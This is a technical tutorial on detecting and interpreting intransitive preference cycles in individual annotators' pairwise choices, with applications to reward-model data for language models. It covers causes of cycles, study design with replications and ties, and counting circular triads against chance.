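# Detecting and interpreting intransitive cycles in individual annotators' pairwise choices

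## What a preference cycle is and what can produce one

A preference cycle is a chain of pairwise choices that returns to its start, as when someone picks A over B, B over C, and then C over A. Psychologists and economists have studied such cycles for decades, largely because most theories of rational choice rule them out. Cycles also matter in machine learning, where developers of language models collect pairwise choices between AI outputs to train a reward model, a program that gives each output a single score. An annotator is anyone who makes such choices, including, in some recent work, an AI model.

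In pairwise choice, an annotator sees two items at a time and picks the better one. Many studies use forced choice, where the annotator must pick one and cannot declare a tie. Five items make ten pairs, and ten items make 45. A directed graph can show the choices, with a dot for each item and, for each pair, an arrow from the chosen item to the rejected one. A cycle is a route along the arrows that ends at the dot where it began.

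Choices are transitive if, whenever the annotator picks A over B and B over C, the annotator also picks A over C. If the annotator must choose an item from every pair and the choices are transitive, they form a ranking. Three items form three pairs, so there are eight possible results, which *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* (Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1995) sets out. Six are rankings, in which one item wins twice, another wins once and the last never wins. In the other two, called circular triads, every item wins once. The paper takes this term from Kendall and Babington Smith (1940).

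Cycles can be longer than three items, but checking every triad is enough to tell whether a complete set of choices contains a cycle. Suppose an annotator chose A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over A. If they also chose C over A, then A, B and C form a circular triad. If they chose A over C, then A, C and D form one. Any longer cycle can be shortened in the same way until only three items remain.

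### Why one score per item cannot reproduce a cycle

An annotator who gives each item a score and always picks the higher one cannot produce a cycle. If they choose A over B and B over C, then A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C. A therefore scores higher than C, so they cannot choose C over A. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, pointed out that this holds however the annotator arrives at the scores. They could add up an item's merits, multiply them or go by gut feeling, as long as each item ends up with one score.

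Real annotators do not always answer the same question the same way, so most models work with probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual choice for reward models, gives items A and B the scores a and b and sets

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. The log-odds that A beats B are a − b, the difference between their scores. For three items, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are a − b, b − c and c − a, which always add up to zero. If the annotator favoured A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability above one half, all three log-odds would be positive and could not add up to zero, so the model cannot represent such a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from this restriction and proposes a reward model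 with an extra component for cycles.

The restriction applies to probabilities, so a single pass through the pairs can still produce a cycle by chance. If the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, the model fixes the odds of A over C at 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. The chance of seeing A over B, B over C and C over A is then 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5, or 4/45. The chance of the opposite cycle is 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5, which is also 4/45. About 18% of single passes would therefore contain a cycle, split evenly between the two directions. The split is even for any scores, because the log-odds around the cycle add up to zero. The model therefore cannot represent an annotator who tends to produce cycles in one direction more often than the other.

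### Four possible causes

The simplest cause is a slip, where an annotator with a settled ranking misreads an item or clicks the wrong button. Maas and colleagues model this by assuming that each pair has a fixed true choice, that the observed choice matches it with some probability above one half, and that errors on different pairs are independent. Suppose the true ranking is A, B, C and each choice is wrong with probability e. A circular triad then appears with probability e(1 − e), which is 9% when e is 10%. A single error produces a cycle only if it falls on A against C, while an error on either of the other pairs just produces a different ranking. At a 10% error rate, about 27% of triads contain at least one error, and two thirds of those are still transitive. An absence of cycles is therefore weak evidence that an annotator worked carefully.

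Near-indifference under forced choice can produce cycles without anyone making a mistake. Suppose summary A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, but only the gap between A and C is large enough to notice. An annotator who could declare ties would call A and B equal, call B and C equal, and prefer A to C. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, built a theory around this pattern, in which indifference is not transitive because people notice a difference in value only above a certain size. The pattern contains no cycle, but forced choice makes the annotator guess on the two close pairs. One time in four, the guesses will be B over A and C over B, which form a cycle with A over C. If all three summaries are indistinguishable, the chance is also one in four, since two of the eight possible results are circular. Hendel, in *Intransitivity on Paired-Comparisons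 Instruments*, credits earlier research with the idea that cycles depend on how far apart the items are. Forced choice raises a similar difficulty with language models. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, report that the models often refuse to choose, especially on hard ethical questions, and that their responses may include a statement that the choice is random.

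A less obvious source of cycles is a preference that changes between choices. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She chooses the alumni center (A) over the library (B) 20 times out of 30, the library over the coffee shop (C) 20 times out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times out of 30. The student doubts her rationality, but she explains that she always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. From nearest to farthest, the places rank ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday. Each choice follows a transitive order, and the cycle comes from adding up choices made under different orders.

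The same arithmetic produces Condorcet's voting paradox. Suppose three voters rank three candidates xyz, yzx and zxy. The voters with xyz and zxy put x above y, the voters with xyz and yzx put y above z, and the voters with yzx and zxy put z above x. Each majority is two to one, and together the majorities form a cycle, although no voter's own ranking does. Chawla and colleagues trace the observation behind the paradox to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writing on church elections. A cycle in a group's pooled choices is therefore no evidence that any member's choices are cyclic. The adviser is one person with the same three orders. Chawla and colleagues propose that something similar happens in language models, and they describe a model's repeated choices as a mixture of several consistent orderings.

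Changing preferences can produce cycles more often than coin-tossing does. If an annotator follows one of Condorcet's three orders at random on each choice, the cycle x over y, y over z, z over x has probability (2/3)³, or 8/27, and the opposite cycle has probability 1/27. One triad in three is then circular, compared with one in four for coin-tossing. But changing preferences can't explain every pattern of choices. Regenwetter and colleagues add a second adviser, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 70% of the time. No mixture of transitive orders can produce these choices, even though they contain no majority cycle. In such a mixture, B would be ahead of A at most 10% of the time and C ahead of B at most 10% of the time, so the order would be ABC at least 80% of the time, and A would be picked over C at least that often.

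The remaining possibility is that the decision rule itself produces the cycle. For example, an annotator might compare three AI responses rated for accuracy and clarity. R1 has 6 for accuracy and 9 for clarity, R2 has 7 and 7, and R3 has 8 and 5. The annotator cares most about accuracy but does not trust small differences in it. They therefore choose the more accurate response if the accuracy ratings differ by 2 or more, and otherwise choose the clearer one.

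| Pair | Difference in accuracy | What decides | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | 1 | Clarity, 9 against 7 | R1 |
| R2 and R3 | 1 | Clarity, 7 against 5 | R2 |
| R1 and R3 | 2 | Accuracy, 8 against 6 | R3 |

The annotator picks R1 over R2, R2 over R3 and R3 over R1. They would make the same three choices tomorrow, because the cycle comes from the rule and not from a slip or a change of mind. This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" means that the annotator considers the attributes in order of importance, as a dictionary sorts words letter by letter. "Semiorder" is Luce's term for a comparison that ignores differences below a threshold. When a difference is too small to count, the annotator uses another attribute instead of guessing, which makes the cycle systematic.

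Tversky introduced the name "lexicographic semiorder" in 1969. His example was an employer who values intelligence above experience but, knowing that test scores are unreliable, decides by experience when two applicants' scores are close. He noted that Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes had discussed essentially the same example in 1955. He also designed experiments to detect people using the rule, and researchers still disagree about the results.

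Whether the rule produces a cycle depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 1, accuracy would decide every pair and the annotator would rank the responses R3, R2, R1. With a threshold of 3, clarity would decide every pair and the ranking would be R1, R2, R3. Only a threshold above 1 and no higher than 2 produces a cycle with these responses. *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) works through the same dependence for gambles, using a rule that checks three attributes in turn. An annotator who always uses a lexicographic semiorder may therefore never produce a cycle, depending on how the items are spaced.

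The lexicographic semiorder ignores some of the information about each item, but Tversky showed that cycles can also arise when annotators use all of it. He considered annotators who compare two items attribute by attribute, weigh each difference and add up the results. With three or more attributes, this procedure is guaranteed to be transitive only if the weight of a difference is proportional to its size. An annotator who gives one large difference more weight than two differences half its size can produce a cycle. This is consistent with the brief account in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), which attributes cycles in human preferences to different attributes dominating different comparisons.

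### Why the cause matters

More than one of these causes can explain the same choices. Tversky describes a man buying a car whose basic model costs $2,089. He adds power steering because the extra cost seems negligible next to the price of the car, then a radio, then power brakes, which brings the price to $2,593. He then decides he would rather have the basic model than pay the extra $504. He may be following a rule that produces cycles, ignoring small price differences but responding to large ones, or he may have changed his mind about the accessories along the way. If he makes each choice only once, we can't tell from his choices which explanation is right.

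How to handle a cycle depends on what caused it. If the cause is a slip, reversing the mistaken choice recovers the correct ranking. If the annotator is nearly indifferent, the close pairs have no order to recover, and recording a tie would be more accurate than either choice. If the preference changed, the task is to find out what changed, since the adviser's choices make sense once we know the day of the week. If the annotator follows a cyclic rule, there is nothing to correct, because they meant to make each choice. The method that Maas and colleagues developed for decisions about treating cancer of the larynx incorporates this distinction. It overrules unstable choices to obtain a ranking, but if choices that never varied on repetition form a cycle, it stops with a recommendation to reconsider the data.

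The money pump is the classic argument that a cyclic rule is itself a mistake and that the annotator should give it up. Someone who prefers y to x, z to y and x to z should be willing to pay a little for each exchange, and after three payments holds x again with less money. A cyclic rule can also let the order of presentation decide the outcome. If the three AI responses are compared in a knockout, with the winner of one pair facing the remaining response, the response that enters last always wins. Tversky accepted that intransitivity is undesirable in a decision rule, but he doubted that using such a rule is necessarily irrational. Complex items are hard to compare, and over the choices a person usually faces, a shortcut that ignores unreliable differences may come closer to what that person wants than trying to score every item in full.

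## Collecting comparisons that can reveal a cycle

To find a cycle in one annotator's choices, we need that annotator's choice on all three pairs of a triad. If the annotator judged only two of the pairs, the triad is incomplete and we cannot tell whether a cycle exists. Several preference datasets from 2025 and 2026 contain no complete triads.

### One annotator, all three pairs

Researchers can detect a person's cycle among three items only if that person judges all three pairs. This is impossible in datasets with only two items to compare for each prompt. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has two AI responses for each prompt, and three to five people judge each pair. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to one of their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Adding more annotators per pair would not help,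 because their judgments of one pair only show how far people agree about it. The image dataset behind *HPSv3* (2025), for example, has 9 to 19 people judge each pair, but a person's cycle would be visible only if that person also judged the other two pairs in a set of three images.

Other datasets have enough items but leave some pairs unjudged. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons by asking annotators to pick the best of four responses. If someone picks D, we learn that D beat A, B and C, but not how A, B and C compare with one another, so every triad is missing a judgment on at least one pair.

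Spreading the pairs thinly has almost the same effect. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) evaluated 130 texts written to rebut the same claim. These make 8,385 pairs, and each of five evaluators judged a separate random set of 170. The chance that one evaluator's set contains all three pairs of a given triad is about 8 in a million, and 130 texts contain 357,760 triads, so we should expect about three complete triads per evaluator for each claim. This is the only dataset described so far whose format lets us expect any, and they arise by chance. If an evaluator had instead judged every pair among 18 texts, 153 choices would have completed 816 triads. The random sets suit the project's aim of covering all 130 texts.

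The data must also record who made each choice. According to Zhang and colleagues, HH, an older dataset with 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, does not separate the comparisons by annotator. Even if one person had compared all three pairs in a triad, we could not tell from the data.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) adds that the annotator should apply the same criterion to all three pairs. Someone might prefer sentence 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 for grammar, then prefer 3 to 1 because it is more fluent. If the task was to judge grammar, the annotator used the wrong criterion for the third choice. But if the task was to pick the better sentence overall, the change of criterion may be what the researchers want to find, and stricter instructions would remove it.

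### Why a ranking hides cycles

Asking for a ranking takes less work than asking about each pair, since one ranking of five items covers all ten pairs. But a ranking puts the items in a single order, so the annotator has no way to record a cycle.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT ranked between 4 and 9 outputs for each prompt, and that the developers trained a reward model on every pair the rankings implied. Nine outputs give 36 pairs and 84 triads. Because the 36 pairs come from one ranking rather than 36 separate judgments, someone who received only the pairs would find no cycles in the 84 triads, whatever the labeler would have chosen pair by pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that pairs from one prompt are highly correlated, and that a reward model overfits if developers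 simply shuffle them into the training data.

More recent projects use the same format. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts rank three reports, and the researchers use transitivity to derive the three pairwise results. In *Instructions are all you need* (2025), participants rank five responses in each of 50 groups and must order even very similar ones. The format may suit both projects' purposes, but pairs derived from a ranking cannot show whether the annotators' judgments contained cycles.

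Inferring preferences from scores can also hide cycles. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million pairs from three existing datasets. One of them, SHP-2, contains preferences inferred from votes on sites such as Reddit. A comment counts as preferred to another if it appeared later and still has a higher score. These preferences don't belong to any one person, and they can never form a cycle because both time and score put the comments in order.

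Combining several people's rankings by majority can still produce a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox. *TASTE* (2026), in which five raters rank four AI-generated designs for each prompt, includes a check for such pooled cycles. Researchers who need rankings but also want to look for individual cycles could ask the same annotators to judge some of the ranked triads pair by pair on another day.

### Replications and repetitions

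Asking an annotator about each pair in a triad once can reveal a cycle, but not whether it would happen again. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) distinguishes replications, which present the same pair twice within a brief session, from repetitions, which present it in different sessions.

Birnbaum assumes that an annotator's preferences stay fixed within a brief session, so a reversed choice between two replications must be due to error. He uses these reversals to estimate an error rate for each pair. Between sessions, the annotator may also have changed their mind. A study with both replications within sessions and repetitions across sessions can therefore separate errors from changes in preference. In his experiment, participants saw each pair twice in each of 30 sessions and finished all the sessions within two hours, so a session lasted about four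 minutes on average.

Repetitions alone don't show why a choice changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The other 24 cases could be slips or real changes of preference. Replications alone reveal errors, but not whether a cycle would still be there a week later.

Regenwetter and colleagues showed each pair 20 times without grouping the presentations into sessions for analysis. Their tests use the proportion of choices for each pair, such as 14 out of 20. Proportions do not show which choices occurred together, so they can hide a period of cyclic choices. Recording the session, trial number and side of the screen with every choice takes almost no effort and allows later analysis by proportion or by session.

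*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* proposes measuring an annotator's consistency from triads instead, which saves the time of judging pairs twice. But triads reveal careless errors less often than repeated pairs do. An annotator with a settled ranking and a 10% error rate produces a cycle in 9% of triads but reverses 18% of repeated choices.

### Fillers, spacing and position

Repeating a pair is useful only if the annotator judges it afresh instead of remembering the last answer. To make remembering harder, Regenwetter and colleagues rotated through three sets of five gambles and added an unrelated filler choice after every three trials. A pair could not return within the next five trials from its own set, so at least 23 other choices came in between. A gamble also could not appear in two consecutive trials from its set. Each participant made 818 choices: 18 for practice,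 600 that counted and 200 fillers.

The fillers also kept people alert. In some of them, one gamble was plainly better, and participants knew they would play one of their chosen gambles for real, so choosing at random could cost them money.

A companion paper, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), recommends fillers between all comparisons, including those of different pairs. If B against C comes straight after A against B, the first answer may influence the second. Describing choices among five items takes ten probabilities if all choices are independent, but 1,023 if only complete passes through the ten pairs are independent. Fillers make independence of all choices more plausible but do not guarantee it, and Birnbaum reports strong evidence against such independence in experiments of this kind.

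Trial order and the side on which each item appears need the same care. Birnbaum reshuffled the trials for each session and swapped the two sides between replications, so someone who always pressed the same button would disagree with themselves every time, and someone who pressed at random would agree half the time. He excluded two of his 24 participants, whose choices agreed across replications 51% and 54% of the time. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) applies the same idea to ratings of how similar two AI responses are. When the order was reversed, annotators gave exactly the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity.

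That study also included pairs of identical responses to check that annotators were paying attention. For preferences, the equivalent check is a pair with an obvious winner. Someone can fail such a check without being careless. Two of Birnbaum's participants chose the worse gamble in every check, yet were 99% consistent between replications. They seem to have always chosen the gamble with the smaller spread of prizes. For this reason, it helps to look at a person's replications before excluding them.

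### Forced choice or a tie option

Forced choice builds two assumptions into the data: the annotator prefers one item in every pair (completeness) and never prefers each item to the other (asymmetry). A guess between two equally good items therefore looks just like a preference. Regenwetter and colleagues consider it unrealistic to rule out indifference between gambles with complicated trade-offs, and advise researchers to let people express it.

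With a tie option, a triad has 27 possible results instead of eight, but only two are cycles in either case. An annotator who chose randomly among the three answers would produce a cycle about 7% of the time, compared with 25% under forced choice. The tie option also allows Luce's pattern of intransitive indifference to appear, and researchers should count that pattern separately from cycles.

The main drawback of allowing ties is that annotators use them very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' tie rates ranged from zero to 25.7%, and those who chose ties more often agreed less with the consensus. The paper suggests that excessive ties obscure real differences in quality. Ties also leave fewer triads that could show a cycle. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of 821 judgments (18%) were ties. If ties occurred at random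 at that rate, only 55% of triads would have a winner in all three pairs.

Asking how strong each preference is helps with both problems. Participants in the same study could call a response "slightly" or "much" better. After three days, they favoured the same response in 34 of 46 cases where they had first said "much", but in only 17 of 29 where they had said "slightly". The sample is small, but a cycle of three strong preferences probably deserves more weight than one that includes a weak preference. A tie option with a strength scale seems better for detecting cycles. A project that needs a winner for every pair can force the choice and then ask annotators whether the difference was clear.

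### What a project can afford

Five items make ten pairs and ten triads. Birnbaum's design, which presents each pair twice in each of 30 sessions, would require 600 choices. The design of Regenwetter and colleagues, which presents each pair 20 times, would require 200.

Those numbers are manageable with simple gambles. Birnbaum's participants made 780 choices in under two hours, or about nine seconds each. Reading two AI responses takes longer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* selected 15 pairs per participant for a task of roughly 30 minutes, which suggests planning for roughly two minutes per pair. Its participants earned $14 an hour, while Zhang and colleagues paid $28 to $90, depending on country and education. The table applies these rates to one annotator, without fillers. Its last row is a reduced design.

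| Design | Choices | Hours | Cost at $14 an hour | Cost at $28–90 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five items, two replications in 30 sessions | 600 | 20 | $280 | $560–1,800 |
| Five items, 20 presentations per pair | 200 | 6.7 | $93 | $187–600 |
| Five items, one pass | 10 | 0.3 | $5 | $9–30 |
| Five separate triads, two replications in two sessions | 60 | 2 | $28 | $56–180 |

*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk much less, at one cent per comparison. At that rate, 600 choices would cost $6. But a worker who spent two minutes on each would earn 30 cents an hour, so careful reading seems unlikely.

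The number of choices each person makes is a tighter limit. Zhang and colleagues report a median of 67 comparisons per annotator in their own dataset and 19 in PRISM, an earlier one. Six hundred choices about five responses to a single prompt would be far more than either median.

The reduced design fits within 67 choices. It uses five prompts with three responses each, and the annotator judges all three pairs for every prompt. In each session the annotator sees every pair twice, with the sides swapped the second time, and a second session follows a few days later. This takes 60 choices and leaves seven for attention checks. Choices on other prompts can serve as fillers between repeats of a pair. If the choices rotate through the five prompts, and each prompt's three pairs repeat in the same order, 14 other choices separate the two presentations of a pair within a session.

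The most interesting result would be the same cycle in both passes of a session. An annotator who guessed on all three pairs would produce this about 3% of the time, and one with a settled ranking and a 10% error rate would produce it about 0.7% of the time. Four presentations per pair are too few to estimate one person's choice probabilities accurately, so this design can identify annotators and triads worth studying further but cannot replace the larger experiments.

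Separate triads require three choices each, while a complete set of five items covers ten triads with ten choices. But each pair in the complete set belongs to three triads, so one mistaken choice can affect all three, and all ten triads concern the same prompt. Separate triads can use different prompts, so they show whether cycles occur across different kinds of material.

The project should draw some triads at random to learn how often cycles occur in its own data. It can design others so that an annotator's suspected decision rule could produce a cycle, for example by trading accuracy against clarity in small steps. Birnbaum describes designing triads this way as the usual starting point for experiments on transitivity. The project should count cycles in the two groups separately, because including triads designed to produce cycles would inflate the estimate of how common cycles are.

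## Counting cycles and comparing the count with chance

Once an annotator has judged every pair in a set, we can count the circular triads using only the number of times each item won, without looking for them one at a time. Kendall and Babington Smith published the method in 1940, and Kułakowski (2017) gives a proof in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*.

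### From wins to cycles

A triad is transitive if one item beats both of the others and circular if no item does. We can therefore count the transitive triads by counting the cases where one item beats two others, and the remaining triads are circular.

An item with a wins beats C(a,2) = a(a − 1)/2 different pairs of items, so it comes first in that many transitive triads. Each transitive triad has exactly one first item, so this counts none of them twice. Since n items make C(n,3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triads, the number of circular triads is

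T = C(n,3) − Σ C(a_i,2),

where a_i is the number of wins of item i.

Kendall and Babington Smith's example was a dog choosing between six foods. The dog's choices appear in R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)*, the help page for a function that computes T in the statistics language R.

| Food | Chosen over | Wins | C(a,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | Biscuit, chocolate, pear, cheese | 4 | 6 |
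| Chocolate | Biscuit, apple, pear, cheese | 4 | 6 |
| Biscuit | Apple, pear | 2 | 1 |
| Pear | Apple, cheese | 2 | 1 |
| Cheese | Biscuit, apple | 2 | 1 |
| Apple | Meat | 1 | 0 |

Six items make 20 triads, and the last column adds up to 15, so T is 20 − 15 = 5. Four of the five cycles involve the choice of apple over meat. The dog chose meat over each of the other four foods and each of those over apple, so each of the four forms a cycle with apple and meat. The fifth cycle is biscuit over pear, pear over cheese and cheese over biscuit.

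The number of wins per item also gives a quick check for cycles. Iida notes in *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix* that a set of choices without ties is free of cycles only if the wins are n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to 0. If two items have the same number of wins, there is at least one cycle.

### The coefficient of consistence

To compare sets of different sizes, Kendall and Babington Smith divided T by the largest value it can take. T is largest when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. Suppose one item has p wins and another has q, with p at least two more than q. Moving one win from the first item to the second lowers the sum of the C(a,2) terms by p − q − 1, so T rises. When n is odd, every item can win (n − 1)/2 times. When n is even, half the items can win n/2 times and the other half once less. Putting these wins into the formula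 gives

T_max = (n³ − n)/24 for odd n, and T_max = (n³ − 4n)/24 for even n.

The coefficient of consistence is then ζ = 1 − T/T_max. It equals 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. For the dog, T_max is 8 and ζ is 0.375, which R Documentation describes as "moderate consistency".

That description is too favorable. Someone who tosses a coin for every pair makes each triad circular with probability 1/4, so the average count is C(n,3)/4. For six items the average is 5, the same as the dog's count.

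Dividing the average count by T_max shows that random guessing also gives an average ζ above zero, equal to 3/(n + 1) for odd n and 3/(n + 2) for even n. This average is 0.5 for five items, 0.375 for six and 0.14 for twenty. A ζ of 0.4 is therefore close to guessing with six items but well above it with twenty, so comparing ζ between sets of different sizes makes little sense without also giving the chance value.

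### Testing the count against coin-tossing

The usual test calculates the probability that someone choosing by coin toss would produce as few cycles as the annotator did. For small sets, statisticians have worked out the exact probabilities. The last column of the table uses critical values that Iida lists for the 5% level.

| Items | Triads | T_max | Average T from coin-tossing | Largest T that counts as fewer than chance |
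|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | None |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | None |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | None |
| 6 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 1 (just over 5%) |
| 7 | 35 | 14 | 8.75 | 3 |
| 8 | 56 | 20 | 14 | 7 |
| 9 | 84 | 30 | 21 | 13 |

With five items or fewer, judging each pair once can't show that an annotator wasn't guessing, even if the choices form a perfect ranking. Five items have 1,024 possible sets of choices, of which 120 are perfect rankings, so an annotator who chose by coin toss would produce one 11.7% of the time.

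For larger sets there is a chi-square approximation. Under coin-tossing, T has a variance of 3C(n,3)/16. Any two triads share at most one pair, and knowing the choice on that pair does not change the probability that either triad is circular, so the variances of the separate triads simply add up. The approximation rescales T to match the mean and variance of a chi-square distribution:

χ² = 8/(n − 4) × [C(n,3)/4 − T] + df, with df = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/(n − 4)².

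The fewer the cycles, the larger the χ². Because T is a whole number, a continuity correction moves it half a unit towards the mean. With six items and one cycle, the corrected χ² is 44 on 30 degrees of freedom, which gives a probability of about 0.048, compared with an exact value of 0.051.

The formula divides by zero at n = 4 and, according to R Documentation, may be incorrect for fewer than eight items. But Wallace, Dunn-Rankin and Knezek (1998), in *Accuracy of Kendall's chi-square approximation to circular triad distributions*, found that for sets of 5 to 15 items the approximate critical values were never wrong by more than one circular triad. Since a computer can simulate thousands of sets of random choices in a moment, simulation is now the easier choice when exact tables are unavailable.

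Separate triads share no pairs, so a binomial calculation is enough. A guesser produces no cycles in five triads 24% of the time, and it takes 11 triads to bring that below 5%. In the reduced design, five triads are each judged four times, and a guesser would complete all 20 passes without a cycle about 0.3% of the time.

The meaning of a failed test depends on what the researcher assumes. Iida explains that in sensory testing, such as tasting, researchers assume that the items have an order and use T to judge the person. In the analytic hierarchy process, a method for structured decisions, they assume that the person is competent and use T to judge whether the items can be ranked. The same count could lead one researcher to dismiss the taster and another to give up on the ranking, and T alone isn't enough to determine which of them is right.

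### One reversed choice, one cycle or many

T also depends heavily on which choice is inconsistent. Suppose an annotator ranks six items from A to F and makes all but one choice according to that ranking.

| Choices | Wins, A to F | T | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect order | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C chosen over A | 4, 4, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.875 |
| F chosen over A | 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.5 |

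When the annotator picks C over A, the only cycle is A, B and C, because only B lies between A and C. When they pick F over A, each of the four items in between forms a cycle with A and F. In general, reversing the choice between two items k places apart creates k − 1 cycles. Reversing two neighbours creates none, because the result is another ranking.

Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, proposed a measure that treats these cases alike. His index, i, is the smallest number of choices we must reverse to reach an order. It is 1 for both imperfect annotators in the table. For the dog it is 2, since reversing apple over meat removes four cycles and reversing any one of the choices between biscuit, pear and cheese removes the fifth. Finding i is easy for six items but computationally hard for large sets, as the section on building rankings explains. Gerard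 and Shapiro (1958), in *Determining the Degree of Inconsistency in a Set of Paired Comparisons*, had already distinguished two types of inconsistency and derived formulas for computing them.

Whether the F-over-A choice should count so heavily in T depends on why the annotator made it. People confuse neighbouring items more easily than the best and the worst, so a reversal at the extremes is more surprising and could deserve the extra weight. But if the annotator clicked the wrong button, the error was equally likely on any pair, and there is no reason to count it four times.

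Regenwetter and colleagues extend the example to shapes numbered from 0 to 101. One person always prefers the octagon with the higher number, except that they prefer octagon 0 to octagon 2, which makes one cycle. Another person does the same with triangles, except that they prefer triangle 0 to triangle 101, which makes 100 cycles. Reversing a single choice would give either person a perfect order. Regenwetter and colleagues accept a count of zero as a sign of transitivity but doubt that a positive count can measure how far someone is from it. They also find that counts do not track how well a transitive model fits the data.

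The example is a weaker objection to ζ than to T. With 102 items, T_max is 44,200, so ζ is above 0.997 for both people. The distortion is worst in the small sets that annotators can realistically complete, where reversing one choice between the top and bottom items can lower ζ by a large part of its range.

Someone who chose F over A could have been guessing, even though 14 of their 15 choices fit a ranking. That one reversal creates four cycles, and someone choosing by coin toss produces four or fewer about 40% of the time. Slater's index does not rule out guessing either, because six items have 720 possible rankings and we pick the one that fits best after seeing the choices. About 18% of people choosing by coin toss would end up within one reversal of some ranking. With ten items, the same mistake would matter much less, because reversing the choice between the top and bottom items would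 give a T of 8, against a chance average of 30 and a standard deviation of 4.7.

### How many cycles slips produce

Random choice is a weak baseline, since almost all annotators who read the items will produce fewer cycles than chance if the set is large enough. It is more useful to compare an annotator's count with the count expected from someone who has a stable ranking but sometimes makes mistakes.

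The earlier formula for slips, e(1 − e), adds up the probabilities of two cycles. If the true order is A, B, C, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A requires an error on A against C and correct choices on the other two pairs, which has probability e(1 − e)². The opposite cycle requires errors on both neighbouring pairs and a correct choice on A against C, which has probability e²(1 − e). Together these come to

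e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

At an error rate of 10%, the first cycle appears in 8.1% of triads and the second in only 0.9%, so slips alone can make one direction nine times as common as the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two directions are equally likely.

The average count for a full set is C(n,3) × e(1 − e), since averages add up even when triads share pairs. At e = 0.1, an annotator would produce 1.8 cycles among six items and 10.8 among ten. We can also work backwards. If a proportion p of triads is circular, the error rate that would explain it is

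e = (1 − √(1 − 4p))/2.

This equation has a solution for any p up to 1/4, at which point e is one half. So we can't rule out slips from a count at or below the chance average alone, although the error rate needed to produce that count may be too high to believe.

A low cycle count does not prove that the annotator was accurate, either, because only about a third of the triads that contain an error are circular at an error rate of e = 0.1. The fraction stays close to a third at lower error rates and is 32% at e = 0.3.

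Real errors probably produce cycles even less often than this, because they tend to fall on close pairs. Suppose the annotator gets A against B and B against C wrong 15% of the time each but never errs on A against C. The average error rate is still 10%. A cycle now requires both errors, which happens in 2.25% of triads, while 27.75% contain at least one error, so only about one faulty triad in twelve contains a cycle. An annotator can even have a perfect ζ while ignoring the instructions. Someone asked to judge accuracy who always picks the longer response will never produce a cycle, as long as no two responses are the same length.

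### Missing pairs and ties

The formula for T needs a judgment on every pair. If an annotator chose A over B and A over C but never judged B against C, the formula would still count the three as a transitive triad. In an incomplete design, we have to find the complete triads and check each one for a cycle. If there are m complete triads, the number of cycles expected by chance is m/4, with variance 3m/16, by the same reasoning as before. T_max no longer applies, and neither does ζ, which depends on it.

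Missing pairs can also hide longer cycles. An annotator who chose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, but never judged A against C or B against D, has made a cycle without completing any triad. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle around these four pairs one time in eight. With incomplete data, it is therefore worth searching the whole graph of choices for cycles of any length and comparing the result with simulated coin tosses on the same pairs.

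When annotators can declare ties, Kułakowski counts two patterns besides the cycle as inconsistent triads. In one, the annotator ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. In the other, they prefer A to B and B to C but tie A with C. Four items form four triads, and allowing ties raises the maximum number that can be inconsistent from two to four.

The first of these patterns is Luce's intransitive indifference, so an index that counts it as inconsistent penalises annotators who have a consistent order but can't see small differences. For example, if four summaries, A to D, are evenly spaced in quality, an annotator might judge neighbours to be tied and get every other pair right. Two of the four triads, ABC and BCD, would then count as inconsistent, although there is no cycle.

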